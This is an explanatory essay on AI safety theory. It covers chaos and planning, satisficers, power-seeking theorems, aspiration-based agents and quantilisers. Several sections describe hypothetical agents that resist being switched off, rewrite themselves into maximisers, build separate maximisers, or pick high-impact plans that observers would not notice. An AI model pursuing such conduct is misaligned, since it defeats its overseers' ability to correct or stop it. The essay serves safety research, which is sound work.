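Within the horizon, a planner can use sensitivity to choose among many outcomes. After each bounce, a pinball can go to either of the two other disks, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible routes for the ten bounces after the first. Errors grow at least fivefold with each bounce, so the range of aims that leads to any one route is at most 1/5^10 of the disk's width. A player who could aim to within an atom's width could choose the route, whereas a ball fired at random towards the first disk follows a given route less than once in nine million tries, and stays between the disks for ten more bounces less than once in 9,000.

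If one of those routes scores far higher than the others, the best plan is the one that triggers it. Nobody watching the launch would notice anything unusual, because it looks like millions of launches that lead nowhere. AI Impacts describes a popular story in which an AI system isolated from the world says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call such arguments ridiculous, because several steps in the chain would depend on things no intelligence could predict. Their objection holds for long chains. But a planner that could predict far enough ahead would look for such plans, because a tiny action with an enormous effect takes almost no effort.

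### Fifty decisions, with and without chaos

Without chaos, if each option adds a fixed amount to the total, the best plan for the planner with 50 decisions scores about 11.5, as before. That figure is 50 × 1.62/√50, because the best of ten options is on average about 1.62 standard deviations better than their mean, and the standard deviation of a plan's total is √50 times that of a single decision. If the outcome is so sensitive that changing any decision gives the whole plan a new, unrelated score, the 10^50 plans are separate draws and the best one scores about 15.

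Biologists use the same two extremes to study evolution, with genes in place of decisions. In Stuart Kauffman's NK model, each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes. *Models of Extinction* explains that when K is 0, evolution can reach the best combination by improving one gene at a time. When every gene depends on all the others, changing any one gene gives every gene's contribution a new random value. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) also describes a version in between, where genes interact only within separate blocks.

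The table applies the block version to the 50 decisions. The last column assumes that the planner knows which decisions interact and can calculate at most a billion scores, counting each combination within a block as one score.

| Decisions per block | Combinations to score | Best plan that exists | Best plan found with a billion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 10^6 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
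| 10 | 5 × 10^10 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| 25 | 2 × 10^25 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 10^50 | 15.0 | 6.1 |

More interaction makes the best plan slightly more extreme but vastly harder to find. When all 50 decisions interact, a planner with a realistic budget ends up at 6.1, well below the 11.5 it could reach with almost no effort if none of them did. Improving the plan one decision at a time doesn't help much either. A plan has 450 neighbours that differ from it in one decision, so its chance of beating all of them is 1 in 451. Step-by-step improvement would therefore get stuck at any of about 2 × 10^47 plans, and their average score is only about 3. Complete sensitivity favours extreme plans only if the planner has a shortcut or enormous computing power.

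These figures also hold only if the planner predicts every outcome perfectly. If it can predict only a share p of the variance in scores, the expected scores have a standard deviation of √p instead of 1, and the best expected score shrinks by the same factor. With p = 25 per cent, the best of 10^50 separate draws falls from 15 to 7.5, and the best of a billion from 6.1 to 3. With p = 1 per cent, they fall to 1.5 and 0.6. The actual score will differ from the expected score by chance, but the planner can't select for that difference.

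A short horizon also reduces the number of plans the planner can tell apart. Suppose each of the 50 steps contributes equally to the variance and the planner can predict only the first 12. It can then predict 24 per cent of the variance. Only the first 12 decisions affect its forecast, so it can distinguish 10^12 plans. If those are separate draws, the best has an expected score of about 3.5.

### Re-planning with feedback

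The calculations so far assume a planner that fixes all its actions in advance. An agent that observes what happens and adjusts its next action faces a much easier problem. To plan 50 bounces in advance, the pinball player must aim to within 2 × 10^−37 metres, which is impossible. If the player could nudge the ball back to within a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce, the error would grow only to about 5 millimetres before the next correction, whether the plan covered 50 bounces or 5,000.

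Engineers call the first approach open-loop control and the second closed-loop control. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published the best-known closed-loop method for chaotic systems. A chaotic system keeps passing close to many repeating paths that it can't stay on by itself. The controller picks one, waits until the system comes near it, and then applies small corrections to keep the system on it. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015), which applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft in orbit, notes that the method works without a detailed model of the system.

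Chaos can make control easier. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that small adjustments barely change a system that has settled into a stable cycle, but can move a chaotic system into many different behaviours. Controllers can also use this sensitivity to move a system quickly to a chosen state, according to *Optimal targeting of nonlinear chaotic systems using a novel evolutionary computing strategy* (2016). However, the controller may have to wait a long time before the system comes close enough to the desired path.

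Feedback undermines the protection that comes from averaging. Suppose a chaotic process unpredictably determines how good each of the ten options is at each of the 50 steps. Every fixed sequence of actions then has an expected score of 0, so searching through them is pointless. But an agent that can see how good the options are at each step, and takes the best one, will score about 11 on average. That is nearly as much as the best plan scores when everything is predictable and each option adds a fixed amount. Since a plan can be a rule for choosing actions, a maximiser that compares such rules will find this one, even though it can't predict which actions the rule will lead to.

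However, an agent that relies on feedback must keep observing and acting. If someone disconnects it, the errors grow again and the system drifts from the agent's target. A plan that needs constant corrections therefore gives people more opportunities to notice and stop it than one that works through a single early nudge.

### How far does chaos limit a very capable planner?

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. They write that extra intelligence becomes much less useful when it can't provide better predictions to plan with, so it has diminishing returns in a chaotic system. For example, they argue that if parts of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle, a superintelligent system can't manipulate a person by simulating them, testing thousands of messages on the simulation, and sending the one that works.

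The pinball example supports the claim about prediction much better than the claim about ability. Heninger explains that professionals do well by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic, so they don't need to predict 12 bounces. Their strategy is as much evidence that a player can get a high score by avoiding the chaos as it is for Heninger's interpretation that chaos limits skill.

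Readers made similar objections in comments on the forum version of *superintelligence is not omniscience*. One pointed out that people prepare for whatever weather comes as well as forecasting it. Another wrote that a capable system asked to solve a problem would produce plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. The same reader thought the essay had merged two claims, since a system could fall far short of omniscience and still be far more capable than any human.

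The argument from chaos would also apply to people, who live in the same unpredictable world and still build cities and travel to the Moon. Chaos would keep a more capable planner near the human level only if people had already found most of what can be predicted or controlled. Neither the pinball calculation nor the ten-day limit on weather forecasts is evidence that they have.

The commenters disagreed about how far control can replace prediction. One called chaotic systems "steerable", because someone who knows the state of such a system well enough can direct it with very little force. Others replied that no agent can control more than it can predict, and that steering takes continual intervention. One of them added that other agents in the system can cancel out a nudge if they have faster feedback, and can make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on random numbers. Such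 reactions are a serious obstacle to the story about the tone of voice, since the people in the chain would be pursuing their own aims and correcting their own mistakes.

Heninger and Johnson concede much of this. AI Impacts lists ways around chaos, such as redesigning a system to remove it or controlling which pattern of motion occurs, and concludes that there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones. One of its examples of partial control is weather, though cloud seeders have to adjust to new conditions every day. Heninger and Johnson also doubt Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligent one over long periods, and think chaos narrows the gap in skill without bringing it close to zero.

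The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long, exact chain of unobserved events. It does much less to stop plans that work in many different circumstances, or that correct themselves along the way, and those can be just as extreme.

Chaos may even lead a maximiser to choose one kind of extreme plan. Heninger and Johnson suggest that any intelligent planner has a reason to reduce the chaos around it, because planning is easier in a predictable world. They compare this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. For example, a planner that wants reliable harvests could keep adapting to the weather, or it could clear the countryside and grow everything in sealed buildings. If plans are scored only on the harvest, the second may well score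 higher.

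## Does accepting a good-enough plan keep an agent away from extreme ones?

A planner that needs only an adequate harvest can get one by ordinary farming or by clearing the countryside. Its choice depends on what kind of satisficer it is. Writers use the word for at least four kinds of agent, which differ in how they pick among acceptable plans.

### Four kinds of satisficer

- One agent examines plans one at a time and takes the first that reaches the threshold, like Simon's chess player.
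- Another draws at random from all the plans that reach the threshold.
- Another caps the score, so that everything above the threshold counts the same as the threshold, and takes the plan with the highest expected capped score.
- Another takes the plan with the highest probability of reaching the threshold.

If an agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, which plan it takes depends on the order of its search. If it tries plans at random, scores follow the normal curve and the threshold is 2, it will look at about 44 plans on average and accept a random one of the acceptable plans. For the planner with 50 decisions, where each option adds a fixed amount to the score, a search that starts from an average plan and improves one decision at a time reaches 2 after about nine improvements and stops there. But a search that starts by combining the best option for every decision first finds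 the plan that scores 11.5, and the agent accepts it because it is above the threshold.

An agent that caps its score, or that maximises its chance of reaching the threshold, is still a maximiser. A reader showed this for the second kind of agent in a comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. If every outcome that reaches the threshold has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, a plan's expected utility equals its chance of reaching the threshold. The table shows which plans these agents prefer when the threshold is 2 and every plan's outcome varies by one standard deviation around its expected score.

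| Plan's expected score | Average score, capped at 2 | Chance of scoring at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 50 per cent |
| 4 | 1.99 | 97.7 per cent |
| 11.5 | 2.00 | All but 1 in 10^21 |

Both measures keep rising with the expected score, so both agents pick the plan at 11.5, as an ordinary maximiser would. Moving from 4 to 11.5 raises the capped score by less than 0.01, so even a small penalty for effort or side effects could change the choice. But someone has to add that penalty, because the threshold doesn't include one.

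The two agents can choose differently when a plan involves a gamble. Suppose the threshold is 9, and one plan yields 8 for certain while another yields 9 or nothing on a coin toss. The agent with the capped score takes the certain 8, and the agent that maximises its chance of success takes the gamble.

Armstrong's satisficer instead compares a plan's expected score with the threshold. With a threshold of nine paperclips, it would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 of them, since the average is ten. One of Armstrong's readers thought it more intuitive to cap each outcome at nine before averaging, which protects against long shots like this one by making them practically worthless.

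### How much of the acceptable set is extreme?

Drawing at random from the acceptable plans looks like the safest of the four rules. If scores follow the normal curve, nearly every acceptable plan lies just above the threshold, wherever the designers put it, so the agent rarely draws a plan with a much higher score. With a threshold of 2, about 2.3 per cent of all plans are acceptable. About 0.003 per cent of all plans score above 4, which is 0.14 per cent of the acceptable ones, so the agent draws one about once in 700 tries. With a threshold of 4, about two in a hundred billion acceptable plans score above 8.

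Under a Pareto tail with exponent α, the share of acceptable plans that exceed k times the threshold is 1/k^α, whatever the threshold is. With α = 1 and a threshold of 10, 10 per cent of acceptable plans exceed 100 and 1 per cent exceed 1,000. With α = 3, only one acceptable plan in a thousand exceeds ten times the threshold, but one in eight exceeds twice the threshold. Designers who don't know how heavy the tail is can't tell how much protection a threshold gives.

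A plan with a moderate score can also be extreme. Suppose one plan in 1,000 does severe hidden harm. If harm is unrelated to score, the same proportion of acceptable plans are harmful, so the threshold doesn't increase the risk. But harmful shortcuts often raise the score. If half of the harmful plans reach the threshold of 2, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others, harmful plans make up about 2.2 per cent of the acceptable set. The agent would then choose one about once in 46 tries, instead of once in 1,000.

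### Building or becoming a maximiser

The figures above treat plans as sequences of ordinary options, but an agent that can write software also has options such as changing its own decision rule. Armstrong's 2011 argument starts from the observation that a satisficer sometimes passes over the decision with the highest expected score, which a maximiser always makes. The expected score is therefore at least as high with a maximiser of that score in the world as with an otherwise equal satisficer, unless other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.

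So if a satisficer has a strategy for reaching its target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser choose the strategy. Armstrong argues that modifying itself is the easier way when doing so is simple and the strategy is complicated. He concludes that unless programmers find a very good way to prevent this, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

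The inequality shows only that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, which is less than the post's title claims, because "want" suggests a preference. One reader asked why an agent that already expects to meet its target wouldn't stay as it is. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the target by itself, while staying a satisficer might not. If remaining a satisficer were enough to meet the target, the agent would never do anything.

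Another reader, BruceyB, gave a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target, so her expected score is (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected score of (8 + 10)/2, or 9, which meets it.

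The example depends on Sally deciding one step at a time. If she could choose a whole plan and commit to it in advance, the rule "refuse the first prize" would have an expected score of 9, and she could follow it without rewriting anything. Armstrong accepted this, but added that such an agent would behave like a maximiser in many situations anyway. That overstates the similarity when the target is easy because, as another reader pointed out, when several plans meet the threshold, an agent that chooses whole plans can still use its original rule to pick among them.

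Forbidding self-modification would not be enough, since the agent could build a separate maximiser. One commenter considered this the real problem. A simple and effective way to reach a target is often to build something that gathers resources, which may keep gathering them after the satisficer's target is met. Requiring the agent to keep meeting its threshold in future doesn't help much either. Armstrong tried to design such an agent and found that it would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expected score can't fall if no new information arrives.

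He returned to the subject in March 2015 with three posts in a week, according to GreaterWrong's *Satisficer*, an index of forum posts. The first, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, makes a simpler and stronger argument. An agent has a target of 0.5 and one minute to reach it, which it can do by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The satisficing rule allows the agent to press the button and do nothing else. It also allows the agent to first turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything, provided that the button still gets pressed, or to send out a machine that turns the universe into cream cheese. The rule neither defines a minimum nor prefers it, although people imagine that a satisficer would do the minimum necessary.

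This version doesn't assume anything about what satisficers want. How often the agent would pick such a plan again depends on the selection rule. If the agent draws at random from the acceptable plans, it depends on how many of them involve building a maximiser. If the agent tries short plans first and takes the first acceptable one, "write a maximiser and run it" may come up early, because it is short and works for almost any target. A base distribution of human plans would give it very little weight, though a quantiliser could still end up delegating to a maximiser.

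### Why most goals favour keeping options open

A satisficer may also resist being switched off even if it builds nothing and doesn't score especially high. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem about this for a wide range of decision rules.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximiser chooses death in the two where death gets 10, and survives in the other four. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two where death gets 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. The satisficer is therefore more likely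 to survive than die under two assignments, and is never more likely to die than survive.

The general result concerns a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B. A decision rule is n-retargetable from A to B if every utility function that makes the agent favour A has n rearrangements that make it favour B, and no two of those functions share any of these n rearrangements. Among all the rearrangements of any utility function, at least n times as many then make the agent favour B as make it favour A, because each one that makes it favour A has n of its own that make it favour B.

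Turner and Tadepalli show that this holds for agents that maximise their score, agents that minimise it, satisficers that choose at random, best-of-N sampling, and quantilisers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. In each case, n is the number of copies of A that B contains, where a copy is a set inside B that matches A once the outcomes are relabelled. The theorem extends to any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities.

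Suppose that one of the ten options at the planner's first decision switches it off, which leads to a single outcome, while the other nine lead to 9 × 10^49 different outcomes, and that the scores are shuffled among all the outcomes. A maximiser switches itself off only if that outcome gets the top score, which happens in about one shuffle in 10^50. A satisficer with a threshold of 2 finds being switched off acceptable in 2.3 per cent of shuffles, but it then picks at random between that outcome and 2 × 10^48 other acceptable ones, so it practically never switches itself off. An agent that considered the off switch first and took the first acceptable option would switch itself off in 2.3 per cent of shuffles. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because its choice depends on the order of search as well as on the scores.

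The result is less alarming than the word "power" may suggest, because it also applies to a rule that ignores the utility function and picks an outcome at random. Such a rule has no drive to survive and keeps its options open only because most outcomes are reached that way. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that satisficing is as dangerous as maximising in any particular case. It does show that a threshold alone doesn't counteract the advantage of the larger set.

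The theorem counts rearrangements of a utility function, but designers choose a utility function on purpose and may pick one that gives a high score to being switched off on request. The theorem also requires the set of available options to stay the same when the outcomes are relabelled, which may not be true in real situations. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build an agent that seeks power over the world. They also set aside decision rules that aren't retargetable and agents whose goals match human interests.

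The proof for quantilisers depends on a uniform base distribution. It swaps the scores of outcomes in A and B, which swaps the agent's chances of choosing them. If the base distribution comes from human behaviour, a familiar outcome may have a million times the weight of an outlandish one. Swapping their scores then doesn't swap their chances of being chosen, so the counting argument fails.

### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

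A satisficer that needs a score of 2 also accepts 11.5, because its goal has no upper limit. The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, adds one. In the project's simplest design, the agent has to make its expected total score equal a target, called an aspiration, so overshooting counts as failure just as falling short does.

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still get in each situation and after each action.
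2. It gives each action a target of its own, namely the achievable total closest to the current target. It then picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and another whose target is no lower.
3. It randomises between the two, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
4. Once it sees what happened, it sets a new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals of its new situation.

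SatisfIA's example is an agent that should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to a market, or take public transport, which has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market it can buy three apples or six. One solution is to walk to the market and buy three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. If the agent takes public transport instead, its expected total can be anything from 2 to 4, so 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If it arrives in time, the range becomes 3 to 6, and the agent again aims a quarter of the way up, at 3.75. It averages 3.75 by buying three apples three-quarters of the time and six otherwise. Since it arrives in time on two-thirds of trips, its overall average is 2.5.

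The project proves that this always works if the world model correctly predicts the probabilities of all transitions and the initial target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals. The proof assumes that the number of situations is finite and that the agent never returns to an earlier one.

SatisfIA points out that an agent can achieve an exact average by mixing extremes. An agent that had to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. For the planner with 50 decisions and fixed amounts, the best plan scores 11.5 and the worst about −11.5. Choosing the best with a probability of 59 per cent and the worst otherwise gives an expected score of 2, but the actual score is always close to 11.5 or −11.5. The planner could also randomise separately at each decision between the best and worst option,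 with the same probabilities. Its total would then usually land within a few points of 2, but every action would be extreme. The planner can easily reach 2 without extreme actions, because each decision has to contribute only 0.04 on average, which is well within the ordinary range of options.

The guarantee therefore leaves the agent many plans to choose from, and safety depends on which it picks. Usually only one plan, or a few, will maximise a score, while very many hit a moderate target. SatisfIA proposes using general safety criteria to choose among these plans, but its first attempts show how hard such criteria are to write. In one example, the agent must have 14 apples after a week and can harvest at most six a day. A criterion meant to keep its targets moderate made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. Another, meant to keep each day's harvest moderate, made it harvest nothing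 for four days, two apples on the fifth, and the maximum on the last two. The project attributes these results to both criteria being based on only one step ahead, and suggests criteria that account for more steps. It also warns against strictly minimising any safety criterion, since that would again optimise an imperfect objective, and prefers to keep some randomness in the choice.

Aiming for an exact value can require unusually precise plans, so the project also lets the target be an interval. The same proof works if every interval that the agent passes on to an action or situation is narrow enough.

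An upper limit answers part of Armstrong's 2011 argument. As one of his readers noted, an agent that needs between eight and eleven paperclips has a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many. But the limit gives it no reason to avoid building a maximiser of something else that also delivers nine paperclips. SatisfIA's researchers acknowledge that their agents might "outsource" maximisation, and they leave a rule against causing other agents to maximise outside the project's scope.

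Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also applies to these agents if they choose at random among the plans that hit the target, because that choice depends only on expected scores. If most such plans keep the agent running, it will probably keep running. Only the extra criteria can protect against this, because they can depend on what a plan does as well as its score.

### Several targets at once

A reader discussing Armstrong's post suggested that an agent that needs enough of hundreds of different things would find it hard to neglect anything that people care about. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, make such a design workable. The user names several quantities and a set of acceptable combinations of their expected totals. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples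 and oranges, for at most one euro each. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

The achievable totals form an interval when there is a single quantity, but with several they form a many-sided shape that can be too complicated to calculate with. Dima and colleagues therefore use a simpler shape inside it, which is a triangle when there are two quantities. For d quantities, its corners are the totals of d + 1 reference plans, chosen to surround an acceptable point. At each step the agent picks one action freely and d + 1 others that move the expected totals towards the corners. It shifts the acceptable set to fit each action, shrinking it where necessary, and then sets the actions' probabilities so that the free choice is as likely as possible while the expected totals stay within the original set.

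The agent can also treat the probabilities of events as its quantities. A user might require a probability of at least 95 per cent for each desirable event and at most 1 per cent for each undesirable one. The user can constrain a hidden harm this way once somebody has thought of it, but the constraints don't cover harms that nobody has listed.

To guard against unlisted harms, Dima and colleagues use criteria such as avoiding situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, or staying close to what people do in similar tasks. They also regard randomness as a safeguard, because a random action is very unlikely to be "special in a harmful way". This is reasonable for harms that require an unusual plan, but it gives no protection against harms that most adequate plans share, which may include resistance to being switched off.

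The calculation takes time proportional to the number of possible steps from one situation to the next. This is easy for the planner with fixed amounts, which has only 500 options to check. When all 50 decisions interact, the description of each situation has to include every earlier choice, so the number of situations approaches 10^50.

All these guarantees assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. SatisfIA makes this simplification to study the decision rule before adding learning. If the options' apparent gains are pure error, an agent that aims at 2 will get 2 less than it expects on average, compared with 11.5 less for a maximiser. The agent also needs to know the lowest and highest achievable totals. With a single quantity, the reference plans are the maximising and minimising plans, and a user who sets the target at the top of the range gets a maximiser.

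### Thresholds across many models

Long-term planners face the same uncertainty about models, and some use a threshold to deal with it. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine robust satisficing, a norm that RAND Corporation analysts recommend for policy decisions under "deep uncertainty", when the evidence is too thin to settle how likely the possible futures are. A robust plan performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, or of probability distributions that the evidence doesn't exclude.

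One of their examples is a study by Robalino and Lempert of carbon taxes and subsidies for energy-efficient technology. The analysts ran a simulated economy under 1,611 combinations of uncertain parameters, chosen to represent a much larger set. They compared a tax, a subsidy and both together by regret, meaning how much worse each did than the best of the three in the same future. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and the technology either became cheaper at scale or spread as people learned from using it.

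The main argument for robustness is that a plan that is optimal on someone's best guess may be catastrophic on other assumptions the evidence allows. Mogensen and Thorstad find that many rival rules for imprecise probabilities have a similar weakness. For example, a rule that ranks plans by their worst expected result relies on the most pessimistic distribution and ignores all the moderate ones.

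They also raise two difficulties. An analyst who says that a plan is acceptable on most of the distributions needs a way to measure "most", and if that measure is a probability, the analyst is committed to a single distribution after all. For instance, giving equal weight to a model in which a flood has a 10 per cent chance and one in which it has a 30 per cent chance means giving the flood a 20 per cent chance. A defender can reply that the distributions together describe one imprecise state of opinion and aren't rival candidates for the truth. But Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the analysts often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that one of the distributions is correct. The reply is weaker still when the threshold applies to futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen.

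The other difficulty is explaining why robustness should lead to satisficing. An analyst could instead choose the plan that is optimal on the largest number of distributions. Simon proposed a threshold to reduce search, which doesn't explain a preference between two policies already under consideration. A threshold may even permit a climate policy that costs more and cuts emissions less than another in every plausible future. There also isn't much evidence from practice, because the policies will take so long to show results.

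Whether a planner benefits from using many imperfect world models depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the planner picks at random from the plans with an estimated value of at least 2. With one model, the chosen plan is worth about 1.3 on average. If a plan must reach 2 under each of ten models with independent errors, the average rises to about 3.0, but fewer than one plan in a thousand qualifies. If the ten models share the same error, for example because they all leave out the same hidden harm, the average stays at 1.3.

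Choosing a robust plan also doesn't rule out an extreme one. If the agent accepts only plans with small regret, its plan must do almost as well in each future as the best available option, so an agent with enough plans to choose from is nearly a maximiser. A plan that gathers resources and keeps many options open tends to do acceptably in more futures than one that depends on events going a particular way.

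## What does a quantiliser guarantee, and what does it give up?

A satisficer can choose any plan whose score meets its threshold, however unusual the plan is. A quantiliser's choice also depends on how unusual a plan is, because it can raise a plan's probability above the base distribution's by only a limited factor. Taylor proved that this cap limits the expected hidden cost, and that no other rule with the same cap reaches a higher expected score.

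### The definition

Each plan a has a probability γ(a) under the base distribution and an expected score U(a). The quantiliser ranks the plans from highest U(a) to lowest and keeps the top plans whose base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these, choosing each with probability γ(a)/q so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Ties need an extra rule when the tied plans would take the total base probability past q. Turner and Tadepalli share the remaining probability among the tied plans in proportion to their base probabilities. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) puts them in an arbitrary order. Suppose q is 10 per cent and the best plan has a base probability of 5 per cent, so the agent picks it half the time. Two plans tie for second place, with base probabilities of 10 and 5 per cent. Under proportional sharing, the agent picks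 them 33 and 17 per cent of the time. Under an arbitrary order, it picks whichever comes first 50 per cent of the time and never picks the other.

### The limit on hidden cost

No plan ever gets a probability above γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the hidden cost of plan a and is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ Σ γ(a) × c(a) / q = (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

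Suppose q is 1 per cent and the plans in the top share do 100 units of harm on average. One in a hundred draws from the base distribution lands in that share, so those draws alone contribute 1 unit to the base distribution's expected harm. The other plans can't offset this, because no plan's harm is below zero. The argument fails if hidden effects can also be benefits of any size, as Carey proves.

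The theorem covers every non-negative cost at once, so nobody has to specify the cost or even know what it is. It also applies to each kind of cost separately. MIRI notes that designers could ask for low impact in one domain without asking for it overall. An agent might then be free to change medicine a great deal, as long as its base distribution rarely crashes the stock market.

If every plan that leads to a disaster has a cost of 1 and every other plan has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster, so the limit applies to that too. Suppose this probability is 10^−9 in the base distribution of the planner with 50 decisions. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 raises it to at most 10^−6, and reaches that figure only if all the disastrous plans are in the top 0.1 per cent. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the probability stays at 10^−9. A maximiser that draws a billion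 plans from the same base distribution and keeps the best has a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one disastrous plan, and it will choose one if those plans score highest.

The limit gives no protection when disastrous plans make up a fraction q or more of the base plans. If one base plan in 1,000 is disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 could choose a disastrous plan every time without exceeding the limit.

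MIRI also argues that building a maximiser, which worried Armstrong, isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. If people would build one in only a billionth of cases, the quantiliser above would build one in at most a millionth. However, Gillen (2023) warns in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that a quantiliser might still create a maximiser when it modifies itself or builds a successor. His best guess at a remedy is to penalise plans that gain much more power than he would expect from a quantiliser.

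### Why no other rule scores higher

If a rule never raises expected cost by more than a factor of 1/q, whatever the non-negative cost, then it can't give any plan a probability above γ(a)/q. Otherwise, if a cost fell only on that plan, its expected value would rise by more than that factor. The two limits, on expected cost and on each plan's probability, are therefore equivalent, and the remaining step is to find the rule that scores highest within them.

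Let Q(a) be the quantiliser's probabilities, P(a) those of any rival within the limit, and M the lowest score in the quantiliser's top share. The quantiliser's lead in expected score is

Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) × (U(a) − M)

Subtracting M from every score doesn't change the sum, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. For a plan that scores above M, the quantiliser already gives the highest probability allowed, so neither bracket is negative. For a plan that scores below M, the quantiliser gives zero probability, so the first bracket is zero or negative, the second is negative, and their product is at least zero. Plans that score exactly M add nothing. The sum therefore can't be negative, so the rival's expected score can't be higher than the quantiliser's.

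When scores follow a standard normal distribution, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 has a threshold of 3.09 and an average score of about 3.4. No rule that makes each plan at most 1,000 times as likely as the base distribution does has a higher average. If the base distribution covers 10^50 equally likely plans with independent scores, the best plan scores about 15. A maximiser always picks that plan, which has a base probability of 10^−50, so it could raise expected hidden cost by a factor of 10^50.

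The quantiliser's individual choices are also less extreme than the maximiser's. If each option adds a fixed amount to the score, the options the quantiliser chooses average about 0.48 standard deviations above the mean of the ten available, while the maximiser's average 1.62 above it. Most of the quantiliser's plans are long series of choices that are slightly better than ordinary.

Carey points out that a planner that maximises the score minus a penalty for unusual plans can still end up always taking one plan, whose base probability may be tiny. With a uniform base distribution, every plan gets the same penalty, so the planner takes the plan it would have taken without the penalty.

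Quantilising limits the probabilities of outcomes but not their scores. If scores in the base distribution follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3, a quantiliser that samples from the top 0.1 per cent gets an average score about 15.6 standard deviations above the mean. Designers who are worried about extreme scores themselves would need a different rule, or a base distribution that contains no extreme scores.

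### An adversary who chooses the errors

Taylor gave a second interpretation in January 2016, according to LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts. In this interpretation, the score is an estimate of true value, and the designers know only that the size of the error, averaged over the base distribution, is at most k. An adversary who knows the agent's rule then chooses the errors that hurt the agent most.

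The adversary has no reason to make any plan better than its score, so all the errors are overestimates. Overrating plan a by one unit uses up γ(a) of the adversary's budget and costs the agent P(a) on average. The adversary therefore spends everything on the plan for which P(a)/γ(a) is highest, and the agent loses k times that ratio. If the agent keeps the ratio to 1/q or less, it loses at most k/q, and among all rules that do this the quantiliser has the highest average score. So the best rule against this adversary is a quantiliser for some value of q, with

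guaranteed true value = average score of the top share − k/q

Carey states the same guarantee for an agent that learns from human demonstrations, where k limits the average loss from everything the instructions leave out. A teacher can forget to mention a mistake if the demonstrations rarely contain it.

No real adversary chooses the errors, so assuming one needs some justification. In a reply to Altair's *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), Gillen suggests that an optimiser that maximises true value plus error behaves somewhat like an adversary, because it selects for large errors. He adds that he isn't very happy with this account and would like alternatives. The assumption is certainly too pessimistic when errors are normally distributed and independent of true value, since the average true value then keeps rising as selection gets stricter.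 It is more accurate for a score with a loophole, where the errors do fall on the highest-scoring plans.

### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the average score but also raises k/q. Adding plans to the top share raises the guarantee if they score above the current guarantee and lowers it if they score below. When scores vary continuously, the best q is therefore the one at which the threshold equals the guarantee. The table shows the result for normally distributed scores.

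| Average error k | Best q | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 per cent | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 per cent | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 per cent | 3.02 | 2.72 |
| 0.0001 | 0.039 per cent | 3.62 | 3.36 |

q = 0.001 is the best choice only if k is about 0.00028. This would be true, for example, if a disaster with a base probability of 10^−9 did harm equal to 280,000 standard deviations of score and there were no other errors. If k exceeds about 0.4, no top share has a positive guarantee. Taylor's version then has the agent do nothing, assuming that doing nothing is worth 0.

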